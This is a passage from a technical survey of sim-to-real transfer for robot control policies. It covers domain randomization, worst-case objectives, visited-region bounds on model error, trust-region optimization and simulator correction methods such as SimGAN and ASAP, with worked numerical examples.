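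Coverage probably does not explain the whole advantage. Domain randomization averaged only 0.42 m/s, about half the commanded speed, even with standard parameters and no unfamiliar effects. In a separate test with the same command and parameters, its typical speed error was 0.20 m/s. The first test's average implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

Cha and colleagues also ran 2,048 simulated robots per method for 20 seconds each at a commanded 0.4 m/s, using the parameter ranges from domain randomization. The policy trained on those ranges succeeded in 94.1% of runs, compared with 82.3% for ERFI and 99.7% for the new method. With ranges 10% wider, the rates fell to 89.5%, 77.9% and 98.4%. Domain randomization did worse than the new method even in the first test, where its training had covered the full parameter ranges, so its policy may simply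 have learned to walk less well.

All three methods worked on the real robot in a laboratory with an uneven, slippery floor, and they followed commands about equally well. The new method was slightly more accurate in forward and sideways speed, but domain randomization was more accurate in turning.

In a harder test, Cha and colleagues fitted the robot with different feet, which added 3 kg each, put extra batteries on its body, and had it walk at 0.4 m/s on a gym mat 6 cm thick. All the policies trained with domain randomization fell. Some ERFI policies finished, while others fell or veered badly. All three policies trained with state-dependent torques stayed upright and drifted little. This is good evidence that training with state-dependent torques helps on soft ground, but the mat was only 2 m long, about five seconds of walking, and three policies per method is a small sample.

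### Choosing the ranges

Choosing a range of simulated physics means assuming which real machines are possible. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, point out that people usually set the range by hand, and that the choice strongly affects performance on the real system.

Ranges that are too narrow or too wide can both make a robot perform worse. Cha and colleagues trained TOCABI with three sets of ranges. Under standard conditions, the error in its forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. They attribute the larger error with wide ranges, compared with intermediate ones, to cautious behaviour. For instance, a robot that has to cope with ice and rubber may take short steps on both.

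Some randomization brings no benefit. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) compared policies trained with and without it for a four-legged robot. In simulated tests, randomization generally did not make the policies more robust, even to changes in the parameters it had varied, except for delay.

Most methods also draw each parameter independently, as Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note. Real parameters often change together. For example, a heavy backpack raises both a robot's mass and its centre of mass, but with independent draws, much of the training uses combinations that no backpack would produce.

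For fast or precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty. It also recommends testing the policy on parameter values held back from training, which can reveal whether the policy fits its training range too closely.

### Average score or worst case

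If a policy falls on 5% of simulated floors but runs faster on the other 95%, its average performance may still rise. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that this trade-off can be unacceptable where safety matters and engineers cannot test enough, because the dangerous conditions may carry little weight in the average.

The alternative is to maximize the score in the worst simulated version:

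average: max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

worst case: max over θ of min over ξ of J(θ, ξ)

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares its own worst-case method with ordinary randomization and with EPOpt, a compromise between the two that averages only over a policy's worst results.

With a friction range of 0.05 to 0.55, the three objectives choose very different launches for the puck:

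| Objective | Launch speed (m/s) | Simulated floors where the puck slides too far | Stopping distance on the real floor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all floors | 1.90 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Average over the worst half of results | 1.40 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Worst floor | 0.99 | None | 0.25 |

The average launch works on the real floor and is nearly as fast as that floor allows. It is faster than the 1.72 m/s launch from the narrower range of 0.15 to 0.45. Widening the range added floors so slippery that a launch slow enough for all of them would score poorly everywhere, so the optimizer selects a faster launch that fails on the slipperiest floors. If the real coefficient were 0.12, the puck would slide 1.53 m.

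The worst-case launch would also succeed on that floor, but at only half the speed the real floor allows. Its speed depends entirely on the lowest friction in the range, however unlikely that value is. If the engineer had set the lower limit at 0.01, the launch speed would fall to 0.44 m/s.

Some worst-case methods train an adversary, a second program that searches for disturbances that make the policy fail. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues warn that an unrestricted adversary can always create conditions in which no policy could succeed, so the engineer has to limit its power. That limit is another assumption about reality. A worst-case policy is protected only against the simulated versions in its range, so if they all leave out motor delay, the policy is not protected against it.

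### Recent transfers to athletic robots

Despite these limits, randomized training now produces difficult movements on real machines. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to imitate recorded or animated motions, then ran them on robots with no further training (zero-shot transfer). Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a humanoid weighing about 100 kg, crawled on its stomach, turned cartwheels and performed a short breakdance. In these motions the arms, knees or back may touch the ground, so contact errors have many chances to build up.

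Sleiman and colleagues added sensor noise and random pushes during training, used a range of friction coefficients and varied the masses slightly. They kept the randomization moderate because too much can make a policy overly cautious or overly aggressive.

In one of their tests, the Unitree G1 climbed onto and down from a 0.75 m box without sensing where the box was. In training, its starting distance had varied by up to 10 cm and its heading by up to 0.3 radians. Every real trial that started within those limits succeeded, but some that started outside them failed. The robot coped better with box heights outside the training range, climbing onto a 0.55 m box and down from a 0.95 m one after training on heights of 0.70 to 0.80 m.

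These results do not isolate the effect of randomization, because Sleiman and colleagues had also carefully modelled the robots' motors and linkages. For the four-legged Spot, an existing simulator model was good enough for most movements, but for a triple backflip the team had to add the robot's power-limiting software, the saturation of its motor magnets and the losses in its gears. They fitted the motors' efficiencies to data from the real robot, then varied them at random during training.

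## Why accuracy must be tested where the optimized policy goes

Randomized training protects a policy only against errors within the ranges an engineer chose. Finding other errors requires comparing the simulator with the real machine, and the result depends heavily on which motions the engineer compares.

Suppose the puck's floor has a friction coefficient of 0.3 for the first half metre and is polished beyond that, with a coefficient of 0.1. The engineer launches test pucks at up to 1.5 m/s. They all stop within 0.38 m, exactly where a simulator that uses 0.3 for the whole floor predicts. The optimizer then chooses 2.43 m/s, the fastest launch that stops within 1 m in simulation. On the real floor, this puck reaches the polished part at 1.72 m/s and slides 2 m in total. The tests didn't reveal the simulator's error because every test puck stopped before the polished part.

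### The visited region

A policy's visited region consists of the states and actions it actually produces, weighted by how often it produces them. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a probability distribution. Start the real system in its usual way and run policy π. Let D_t(s, a) be the probability that the system is in state s at step t and the policy takes action a. Then

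D_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ D_t(s, a)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight.

The tests also have a distribution, ν(s, a). The mismatch factor compares the two:

c_π = the largest value of D_π(s, a)/ν(s, a)

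If a robot makes hard landings in 0.1% of the tested steps and an optimized policy makes them in 10%, the mismatch factor is at least 100. The factor equals 1 only if the policy visits the same states as the tests, in the same proportions. It is infinite for the puck because the optimized launch spends 88% of its sliding time on polished floor that no test reached.

Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with a helicopter manoeuvre called the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inwards. An engineer might fit a model to flights by an expert, who stays close to the intended circle. A policy optimized in that model can take the helicopter well away from the circle, where the model was fitted to little data and predicts badly, so the real helicopter flies poorly.

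### A bound on the policy's real cost

Ross and Bagnell's Theorem 3.1 shows how much this mismatch can matter. Let J(π) be the total discounted cost of policy π on the real system, so lower is better. Let π̂ be the policy that the optimizer found in the model, and let π′ be any rival policy. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) × H × ε_model

- The planning error ε_plan is the amount by which the rival beats π̂ inside the model. It is zero or negative if the optimizer found the model's best policy.
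- The model error ε_model is an average over the test conditions. For each tested state and action, it adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
- The mismatch factors c_π̂ and c_π′ compare the tests with what the optimized policy and the rival visit.
- The scaling factor H = γC/(1 − γ)² converts model error into total cost, where C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of a step.

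H contains the square of 1 − γ because errors can occur at every step and each one can affect all later costs.

The proof splits the difference in real cost into three parts. With Ĵ for cost in the model,

J(π̂) − J(π′) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)]

The middle bracket is the planning error. Each outer bracket is the model's error in predicting one policy's cost. The simulation lemma limits this error to ½H times the model error averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. The policy visits no state-action pair more than c_π times as often as the tests did, so this average is at most c_π × ε_model.

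Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step. The total cost can then be at most 10, and H is 90. With a model error of 0.001 and a rival whose mismatch factor is 1, the error term grows as follows:

| Mismatch factor of the optimized policy | Error term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 45 |

The last row exceeds the maximum total cost, so the bound gives no information there.

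A model with an average test error of 0.001 can still have a large error in rare situations. Suppose the model is perfect in 99.9% of the tested steps but has an error of 1 in hard landings, which make up the other 0.1%. If a policy makes hard landings in 10% of its steps, the model's average error under that policy is 0.1, a hundred times the test average.

Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the policy's cost reaches the bound exactly. But Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive a tighter limit for models whose error has the same upper limit in every state. They point out that the usual proof counts newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of up to 0.1 in every state, the usual lemma allows one policy's predicted score to be wrong by up to 4.5, while their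 exact limit is 3.1. For an error of up to 0.001, both limits are about 0.045.

### Why optimization raises the mismatch factor

Where the tests collected little data, the model may seriously underestimate the cost. Ross and Bagnell observe that this encourages the learned policy to go there, so a large mismatch factor is likely in practice.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect for planners, which simulate many candidate action sequences and carry out the one with the lowest predicted cost. The paper defines a hole as a plan with a low predicted cost but a high true cost. It proves that the true cost of the chosen plan is at most 2g above that of the best candidate, where g is the model's largest cost error on any candidate.

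A single wrong prediction among many accurate ones can cause a large loss. Suppose a planner looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among 1,000 plans, and the best has a penalty of 2. The model predicts 999 of the penalties correctly but predicts 1 for a plan whose true penalty is 9. The planner chooses that plan, which is 7 worse than the best one, although the model's average error over all the plans is only 0.008.

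You et al. write that only underestimates of cost cause a loss, but their inequality also includes a term for overestimating the cost of the best plan. Such an overestimate can make the planner reject the best plan, just as a simulated floor that is too slippery can make a policy avoid fast turns.

An engineer who has only one round of tests can limit the mismatch factor by spreading them evenly over all states and actions. Ross and Bagnell note that this is often the best choice in that case, but the factor can then grow with the number of possible states and actions. Their simulated helicopter has 21 state variables and 4 controls, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10²⁵ combinations. Spreading tests evenly also usually requires putting the system into any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a real helicopter.

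### Collecting data from each new policy

Ross and Bagnell's alternative is to keep testing as the policy changes. Their algorithm extends DAgger, an earlier method for learning to imitate an expert. It repeats three steps:

1. Optimize a policy in the current model.
2. Collect new data from the real system, half from a fixed exploration distribution ν, such as an expert's flights, and half by running the current policy.
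3. Refit the model to all the data collected so far.

The resulting guarantee no longer contains the optimized policy's mismatch factor:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c_π′ × H × ε_model

Both errors are now averages over the rounds, and π̂ is the best policy from any round. The factor disappears because the data include the conditions each policy visits. In every round, the model's average errors under the current policy and under ν add up to twice its average error on the new data.

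In the hard-landing example, half of the first round's new data would come from the policy that makes hard landings in 10% of its steps. The measured error would rise from 0.001 to about 0.05. With a rival's mismatch factor of 1, the error term would still be 4.5. Measuring the error does not reduce it, but the model can next be refit on data that includes hard landings.

The guarantee is useful only under several conditions:

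- The exploration data must cover what a good policy does. If no good rival has a small mismatch factor, the bound is weak.
- The optimizer must find a nearly optimal policy in the model in most rounds.
- The refitting method must be "no-regret", which means that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight.
- Some model of the chosen form must predict all the collected data well.

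The algorithm can fail if the last condition does not hold. Refitting can correct a wrong friction coefficient, but it cannot add a motor delay to equations that have no delay term. The error on the collected data then stays high, so the engineer can tell that the model needs a different form. By contrast, a model fitted once to a fixed data set can have a low error on that data and still produce a bad policy.

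The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence and a random mixture of all the policies. The last policy often performs as well, but Ross and Bagnell guarantee this only if the visited regions stabilize from round to round.

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter, which stood in for the real system, and fitted linear models to it. The comparison method, Batch, fitted its model only to exploration data. Each method used three kinds of exploration: small random variations around the desired flight, an expert controller, and the expert controller with random noise added to its commands. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

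In the hovering task, each round added 100 transitions (each a state, an action and the next state). The iterative algorithm eventually performed well with all three kinds of exploration, while Batch did so with only one. This held with and without a one-step control delay, which the linear models could not fully represent. The iterative algorithm also eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller came from a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hovering position. Strong noise and delay often pushed the helicopter away from that position, into states where the approximation was less accurate.

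In the nose-in funnel, the iterative algorithm again worked with every kind of exploration and outperformed Batch. In both tasks, an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further expert data, an explanation that supports their even split. These experiments show the benefit of collecting data from the current policy, but they do not test how well the method works given the wear, cost and danger of real flights.

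### When lower prediction error gives worse control

Even in the region where the optimized policy goes, average prediction error can be the wrong thing to measure. The engineer fits a model to predict the next state, then uses it to obtain a high reward, but accurate prediction does not guarantee a high reward. Lambert and colleagues call this problem objective mismatch.

The study also covered 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models that predicted expert runs more accurately tended to yield more reward, but this relationship did not hold on data from a wider range of states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the lowest half-cheetah correlation as 0.07. In the cart-pole experiments, the reward from some models peaked during training and then fell while their prediction error on held-out data was still decreasing.

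As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training data less weight the further it lay from an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance.

*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song et al., 2023) uses an example to show why a more accurate model can give worse control. A policy faces one important choice, where one action leads to a heavily penalized state. One model is wrong only about that choice, and another is right about it but wrong everywhere else. The first has the lower average prediction error, but only the second leads to the right action.

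Vemula and colleagues compare the future cost of the real next state with that of the predicted one, so their criterion ignores errors that do not change this cost. In a test with two models, fitting by prediction error always selected the model that was worse for control, while their criterion came to favour the better one. The criterion requires calculating the policy's future cost in the model, which is difficult for large systems.

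A rerun of the helicopter experiment used a method that improves the policy only along the exploration data instead of searching the whole model for the best policy. The method learned a better policy than Ross and Bagnell's algorithm from the same amount of data. It still fitted the model by prediction error, so the gain came from changing the search.

Recent tests on learned world models, neural networks that predict what a system will do next, show the same mismatch. A study by You et al. trained three models to push a block, identical except for their random starting values. Their prediction errors on held-out expert data were similar, at 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, this error had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while a measure of accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. This supports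 testing in the visited region, although the study used only three runs per setting, and choosing models by the new measure did no better than choosing them by their success rates.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a navigation model that succeeded in 54%, 12% and 20% of long tasks. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst, at 12%. The versions also differed in how much history they used, which may explain part of the result. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models* (2026), a simulated lunar lander's score could rise and then collapse while prediction error kept falling.

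Measuring prediction error under the planner's own conditions is not always enough. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) finds that the errors on successful and failed plans largely overlap, even when conditions differ greatly from the training data. A validation test therefore needs to cover the states the planner reaches and measure a quantity that affects the task.

### Newer bounds for physical systems

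Ross and Bagnell's measure of model error does not suit a simulator that predicts a single exact next state. A prediction that is 1 mm off puts all its probability on the wrong state, so its error is 2, the same as for a prediction that is 1 m off.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures the distance between the predicted and true states instead. If the one-step error is ε, the error in a policy's total score is at most

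γL_r(1 + L_π)ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

plus a term for any error in the reward itself. The constants L_r, L_π and L_f limit how strongly the reward, the policy's action and the next state respond to small changes in their inputs. With γ = 0.9 and L_r = L_f = 1, the score error is at most 90ε for a policy that ignores the state. It is at most 172ε if L_π is 0.05 and 990ε if L_π is 0.1. Above about 0.11 the bound no longer applies. A policy that reacts more sharply therefore needs a more accurate simulator, even if it visits the same states.

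Contact is especially difficult for bounds of this kind. When a phone lands almost squarely on two corners, a tiny change in its angle determines which way it falls, so L_f is very large.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) looks for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most. Its bound includes a coverage constant κ, which must be large enough to cover the mismatch between the data and the states visited by any policy under consideration. If one of those policies would visit states missing from the data, the guarantee does not hold.

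One way to find states where the simulator predicts badly is to train a second policy on the real system and reward it for reaching them. The highest total reward such a policy can earn, multiplied by a constant, provably limits the gap between simulated and real scores for every policy considered. The simulator then learns from the data this policy collects.

In tests on five simulated systems, Dann and colleagues' method reduced error in sensitive conditions, such as ground contact and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. For a pendulum, the method cut error in these conditions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised average error from 0.055 to 0.076, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have rejected the improved model.

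They then trained policies entirely inside the learned simulators. On four control tasks, these policies came close to the best possible score in the original system, while policies from a conventionally fitted simulator failed on three of the four. The original system was also a simulation, and each method used a million steps of it. A physical robot that makes 50 decisions per second would need 5.6 hours for that many steps, and a policy that steers it into hard impacts and joint limits could damage it.

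### What a validation report should contain

A claim about fidelity should state the simulator's intended use and the policies the claim applies to, along with the conditions and quantities it covers, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*. A useful validation report therefore needs the following information.

The report should identify the exact version of the policy that the engineer tested and the controller settings that affect its actions. Yu and colleagues recommend testing the model on fixed policies, then on policies that behave differently, and finally on one optimized in the model. They also propose reporting an exploitability gap, which measures how much an optimizer gains from the model's overoptimistic predictions.

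The report should show how often the real machine was in each important range of states and actions, such as landing speeds, joint torques or slip speeds. A simulated run can help engineers decide where to start testing. For the puck, they would start with the second half-metre of floor. But the simulated run cannot replace the real record, because the simulated puck never enters the second metre, where the real one stops.

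*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error measured from one set of starting conditions carries over to another only if the visited regions overlap enough. If no combination of state and action becomes more than three times as common under the new starting conditions, the average error at most triples. If the new conditions lead to states the tests never reached, there is no such limit. Tests of a robot that starts upright may therefore reveal little about how it recovers from a shove. Chen and colleagues add that a cautious policy makes this worse because it avoids the uncertain states where data are most needed.

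Dann and colleagues suggest reporting the one-step error weighted by the visited region, the distance between short simulated and real trajectories, and the largest difference in score over a set of held-out policies. The score difference matters most for detecting an exploit, and the one-step errors help locate its cause. Yu and colleagues distinguish predictions that start from real measurements from runs in which the policy responds to the model's own predictions. Many models do well on the first and much worse on the second, so the report should state which kind of test it used.

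Re-optimizing a policy changes which states it visits, so the average error measured for the old policy may no longer apply. Suppose the tested policy made hard landings in 0.1% of its steps and the new one makes them in 3%. The mismatch factor is then at least 30, so an average error of 0.001 in the old report could be 0.03 for the new policy.

An accuracy report can remain useful after a small change to the policy. If the new policy visits each state-action pair at most twice as often as the old one did, its average model error is at most double. But the engineer cannot confirm this from simulation alone, because the simulator may wrongly predict which states the new policy will visit. The search that produced the policy also favours low predicted cost, so it may have led the policy to states where the simulator is too optimistic. The engineer therefore needs new measurements from the real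 machine after each re-optimization, starting with the conditions that the new policy appears to visit more often than the old one.

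## Procedures that alternate optimization with real measurements

Engineers can run a few hardware trials during the search instead of testing only the final policy. They can use the results to avoid policies whose behavior the simulator predicts badly, to limit how far the next search may go, or to correct the simulator.

### Learning which policies the simulator predicts well

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and learns where it is accurate. Mouret and colleagues applied it to the four-legged robot whose gaits had lost most of their speed on the real floor. Two parameters define the robot's gait, so the team could map walking distance over the full range of both, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. But many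 gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, and for these the simulated and real motions matched well.

The transferability approach looks for such gaits with far fewer real trials:

1. Simulate a population of 40 gaits. For each, record the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Run a few gaits on the robot and measure how far the real path departs from the simulated one.
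3. Fit a function that predicts this mismatch from the three simulated quantities.
4. Search for gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a small predicted mismatch.
5. Every 20 generations (rounds of the evolutionary search), run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot and refit the function.
6. After 200 generations, choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted mismatch is acceptable.

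The function in step 3 is a weighted average of the measured mismatches, in which similar gaits count for more. Suppose the robot has tried two gaits, one with a body height of 150 mm and a mismatch of 5 cm, and one with a height of 170 mm and a mismatch of 40 cm. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the difference in height, the predicted mismatch is 8.5 cm for a gait at 155 mm and 36.5 cm for one at 165 mm. A weighted average can never exceed the largest measured mismatch, so if the first few trials all have small mismatches, the function predicts a small mismatch for every untested gait.

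With about 10 real trials, the approach found gaits that carried the robot about as far in reality as in simulation. These gaits also carried the real robot further than those from any rival method, including a search on the robot itself that used 20 trials. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one gait found this way covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) argue that learning a simulator's limits is easier than correcting it. A program cannot learn aerodynamics from 20 trials, but many bad solutions are easy to recognize, such as a simulated robot that leaps unrealistically high.

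*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) gives similar trial counts for other machines: 15 for a wheeled robot in a maze, and 25 for a six-legged robot that had to walk on a damaged leg while its simulator still modelled an intact one. According to the survey, the main drawback is that the approach finds only policies that behave alike in simulation and reality, which favours slow, stable gaits over highly dynamic ones. On the four-legged robot, the search missed the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 mm. The search also tends to discard gaits that would do better on the robot than in simulation, because these count as mismatches too.

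### Adjusting the size of the next step

Engineers who design structures and aircraft often pair a cheap approximate model with an expensive accurate one. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, describe how to optimize with the cheap model without following its errors too far. The optimizer may search only within a set distance of the current design, called the trust region. The engineer evaluates the design it selects with the accurate model and calculates

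r = actual improvement / predicted improvement

The region shrinks if r is below about 0.10, grows up to a fixed maximum if r is above about 0.75, and otherwise stays the same size. The engineer adopts the new design only if it is a real improvement.

This ratio is closely related to the test for an exploit. If the current policy is the reference, r is the new policy's real advantage divided by its simulated advantage, so a value of zero or less means that none of the simulated advantage appears in real measurements.

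Before each search, the engineer also adjusts the cheap model so that its score and slope at the current design x₀ match the measured ones:

J_corr(x) = J_sim(x) + [J_real(x₀) − J_sim(x₀)] + [J′_real(x₀) − J′_sim(x₀)](x − x₀)

Suppose a robot walks at 1.0 m/s and an engineer wants to tune its stride rate. Let x be the change from the current rate, in strides per second. The simulator predicts a speed of 1.2 + 0.7x − 0.1x². Trials near the current rate give a speed of 1.0 and a slope of 0.5, so the corrected prediction is 1.0 + 0.5x − 0.1x². The real speed, which the engineer does not know, is 1.0 + 0.5x − 0.6x², because the feet slip more at high rates.

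The first search may change the rate by up to 1 and selects x = 1, with a predicted gain of 0.40 m/s. On the robot, the speed falls by 0.10 m/s. The ratio is −0.25, so the engineer keeps the old rate and halves the permitted change. The next search selects x = 0.5, which gains 0.10 m/s of a predicted 0.225, and the engineer adopts it. After measuring the slope again at the new rate, the procedure continues:

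| Trial | Permitted change | Selected change | Predicted gain (m/s) | Real gain (m/s) | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.400 | −0.100 | −0.25 | Reject, halve the region |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.44 | Accept, keep the region |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.025 | −0.100 | −4.0 | Reject, halve the region |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.019 | −0.013 | −0.67 | Reject, halve the region |
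| 5 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.29 | Accept, keep the region |

The robot now walks at 1.103 m/s, just below the best possible speed of 1.104 m/s, even though the simulator's curvature is still wrong by a factor of six.

Shrinking the region works because the corrected model matches the real slope. For a small step, the predicted gain is proportional to the step's length, while the remaining error is proportional to its square. From the starting rate in the example, the ratio of real to predicted gain is 0.44 for a step of 0.5, 0.90 for a step of 0.1 and 0.99 for a step of 0.01. A short enough step must therefore succeed unless the real slope is zero.

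Alexandrov and colleagues show that this reasoning guarantees convergence. From any starting design, the procedure approaches a stationary point of the accurate problem, where the slope is zero, typically a local optimum. Apart from matching value and slope, the main condition is that each search achieves at least a fixed fraction of the improvement that a straight-line forecast predicts within the region. The result covers problems without constraints and requires a smooth score, but physical contact can easily make the score non-smooth.

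In engineering design, the accurate model is usually a more detailed simulation. The procedure then converges to an optimum of that simulation, so any error in the simulation can affect the result. Removing exploits requires comparison with the real machine, where each evaluation takes more resources and is noisy.

The first difficulty is measuring the slope, which takes at least one extra trial per adjustable parameter. This is manageable for a gait with two parameters but impractical for a neural network with thousands. If slopes are unavailable, engineers can interpolate the low-fidelity model's error between tested points in a way that still guarantees convergence, according to the *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018).

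Noise matters most near the end of the search. Suppose the robot's speed varies by 0.05 m/s from run to run. Confirming the last gain in the table, 0.003 m/s, would take about 2,000 runs of each gait, so a sensible engineer would stop after the second trial. *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) adapts the number of repeated evaluations to the noise as the search proceeds. *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) warns that its algorithm may reject candidates forever, so a limit on the number of trials is also useful.

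A better simulator is still useful. *BISTRO* (2025), a trust-region method for designs with uncertain properties, notes that a more informative low-fidelity model lets the trust region grow, which reduces the number of high-fidelity evaluations.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

Trust-region methods correct the predicted score near one design. An engineer can instead correct the simulated physics so the optimizer can search more widely.

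Google researchers tried this in 2021 with SimGAN, a hybrid simulator that keeps the usual equations of motion but replaces fixed contact and motor parameters with a neural network (Jiang and Tan, 2021, *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*). The network can change friction, bounce or motor strength from moment to moment according to the robot's state, so a simulated motor can weaken at high speed and a hard floor can respond like a soft one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell simulated motion from recordings of the real system. The researchers adjust the parameters until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two, then retrain the robot's policy in the improved simulator.

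With less than 10 minutes of data, the method produced much better policies for a hopping robot and a four-legged one on a soft floor, and it outperformed domain randomization. However, Google had little access to real robots in 2020, so the experiments used a second simulator in place of the real world.

Jiang and Tan write that the physics equations make the simulation obey laws such as conservation of energy. The equations do not make the learned parameters correct, and parameters that change during the simulation can violate energy conservation. If the network made the floor 10% stiffer while a foot rebounds than while it sinks, the floor would return 10% more energy than it absorbed. It is therefore worth running an energy check on a hybrid simulator.

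Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, applied a different correction to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They changed the commands that reach the simulated joints and left the simulator's parameters alone. The method has four steps:

1. Train policies in simulation to imitate human movements, such as kicks and jumps.
2. Run them on the robot, and record its motion and the commands.
3. Replay those commands in simulation, and train a second network to add whatever change in the commands makes the simulated robot move like the real one.
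4. Freeze this network, retrain the policies in the corrected simulator, and run them on the robot without the correction.

If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated robot then fails to jump, like the real one, and the policy has to learn to jump with weaker motors.

Gao and colleagues compared their method with alternatives by training in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and treating another, Isaac Sim, as the real world. The errors below are average distances between body positions. The replay columns compare the two simulators' motion under the same commands, and the last two columns are for retrained policies attempting the hardest movements.

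| Correction | Replay error after 0.25 s (mm) | Replay error after 1 s (mm) | Policy error (mm) | Policies that completed the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 80.8 | 148 | 100% |
| Fitted masses and motor gains | 19.4 | 77.6 | 165 | 100% |
| Network that corrects the next state | 24.4 | 68.1 | 137 | 67% |
| Network that corrects the commands (ASAP) | 19.9 | 37.9 | 129 | 100% |

ASAP had no advantage at a quarter of a second but halved the error at a full second. Fitting the parameters slightly improved the replay but produced worse policies than no correction.

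Data collection on the real robot was much harder. A correction for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded clips, and the violent movements overheated the motors. Two robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, for which 100 clips were enough. Retraining reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a celebration that was not in the recorded data. These improvements are useful, but the tests on the real robot covered only two movements and compared ASAP only with the original policies. An ankle correction can also do little to reproduce a fault elsewhere, such as a weak hip motor.

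*TAM* (2026), which presents a later method for robot arms, notes that corrections like ASAP's usually depend on one policy, task or round of data collection, so a new policy may need new recordings. *TAM* instead trains a torque-adjusting module on simulated pairs of ideal and disturbed motions, and a new task needs no new real data. As in domain randomization, however, the module learns only about disturbances that someone chose to simulate.

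Other recent work adds a small correcting policy to the robot's controller. In *SPARR* (2026), an assembly robot learns this correction from real trials. *VLaRL* (2026) trains the correction entirely in simulation and adds it to large models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. Real success rates rose in all eight combinations of task and model, for example from 67.5% to 100% for pressing a button and from 17.5% to 45% for stacking cups. With a different model, cup stacking already worked much better in reality than in simulation, and the correction added little. *VLaRL* attributes such gaps between simulation and reality to remaining differences in contact and in the models' actions.

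### Keeping each new policy close to the last

ASAP records data from one policy and then optimizes another against a fixed correction learned from those data, which may be wrong in the states the new policy visits. Even if engineers collect new data in every round, as in Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, each new policy has to run once before they have data from it. Limiting how much the policy changes makes that first run less risky.

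Limiting which states a policy visits in simulation is unreliable because the real machine may reach other states. Limiting how much its choice of actions can change is safer. Suppose a policy chooses its actions at random, and in every state the new policy shifts at most 1% of the probability to other actions. Whatever the real physics, a run of 20 decisions then has at least an 82% chance of matching, action for action, a run the old policy could have produced. The figure falls to 37% for 100 decisions, which is only two seconds of motion at 50 decisions per second, so even a tight limit does not replace new measurements.

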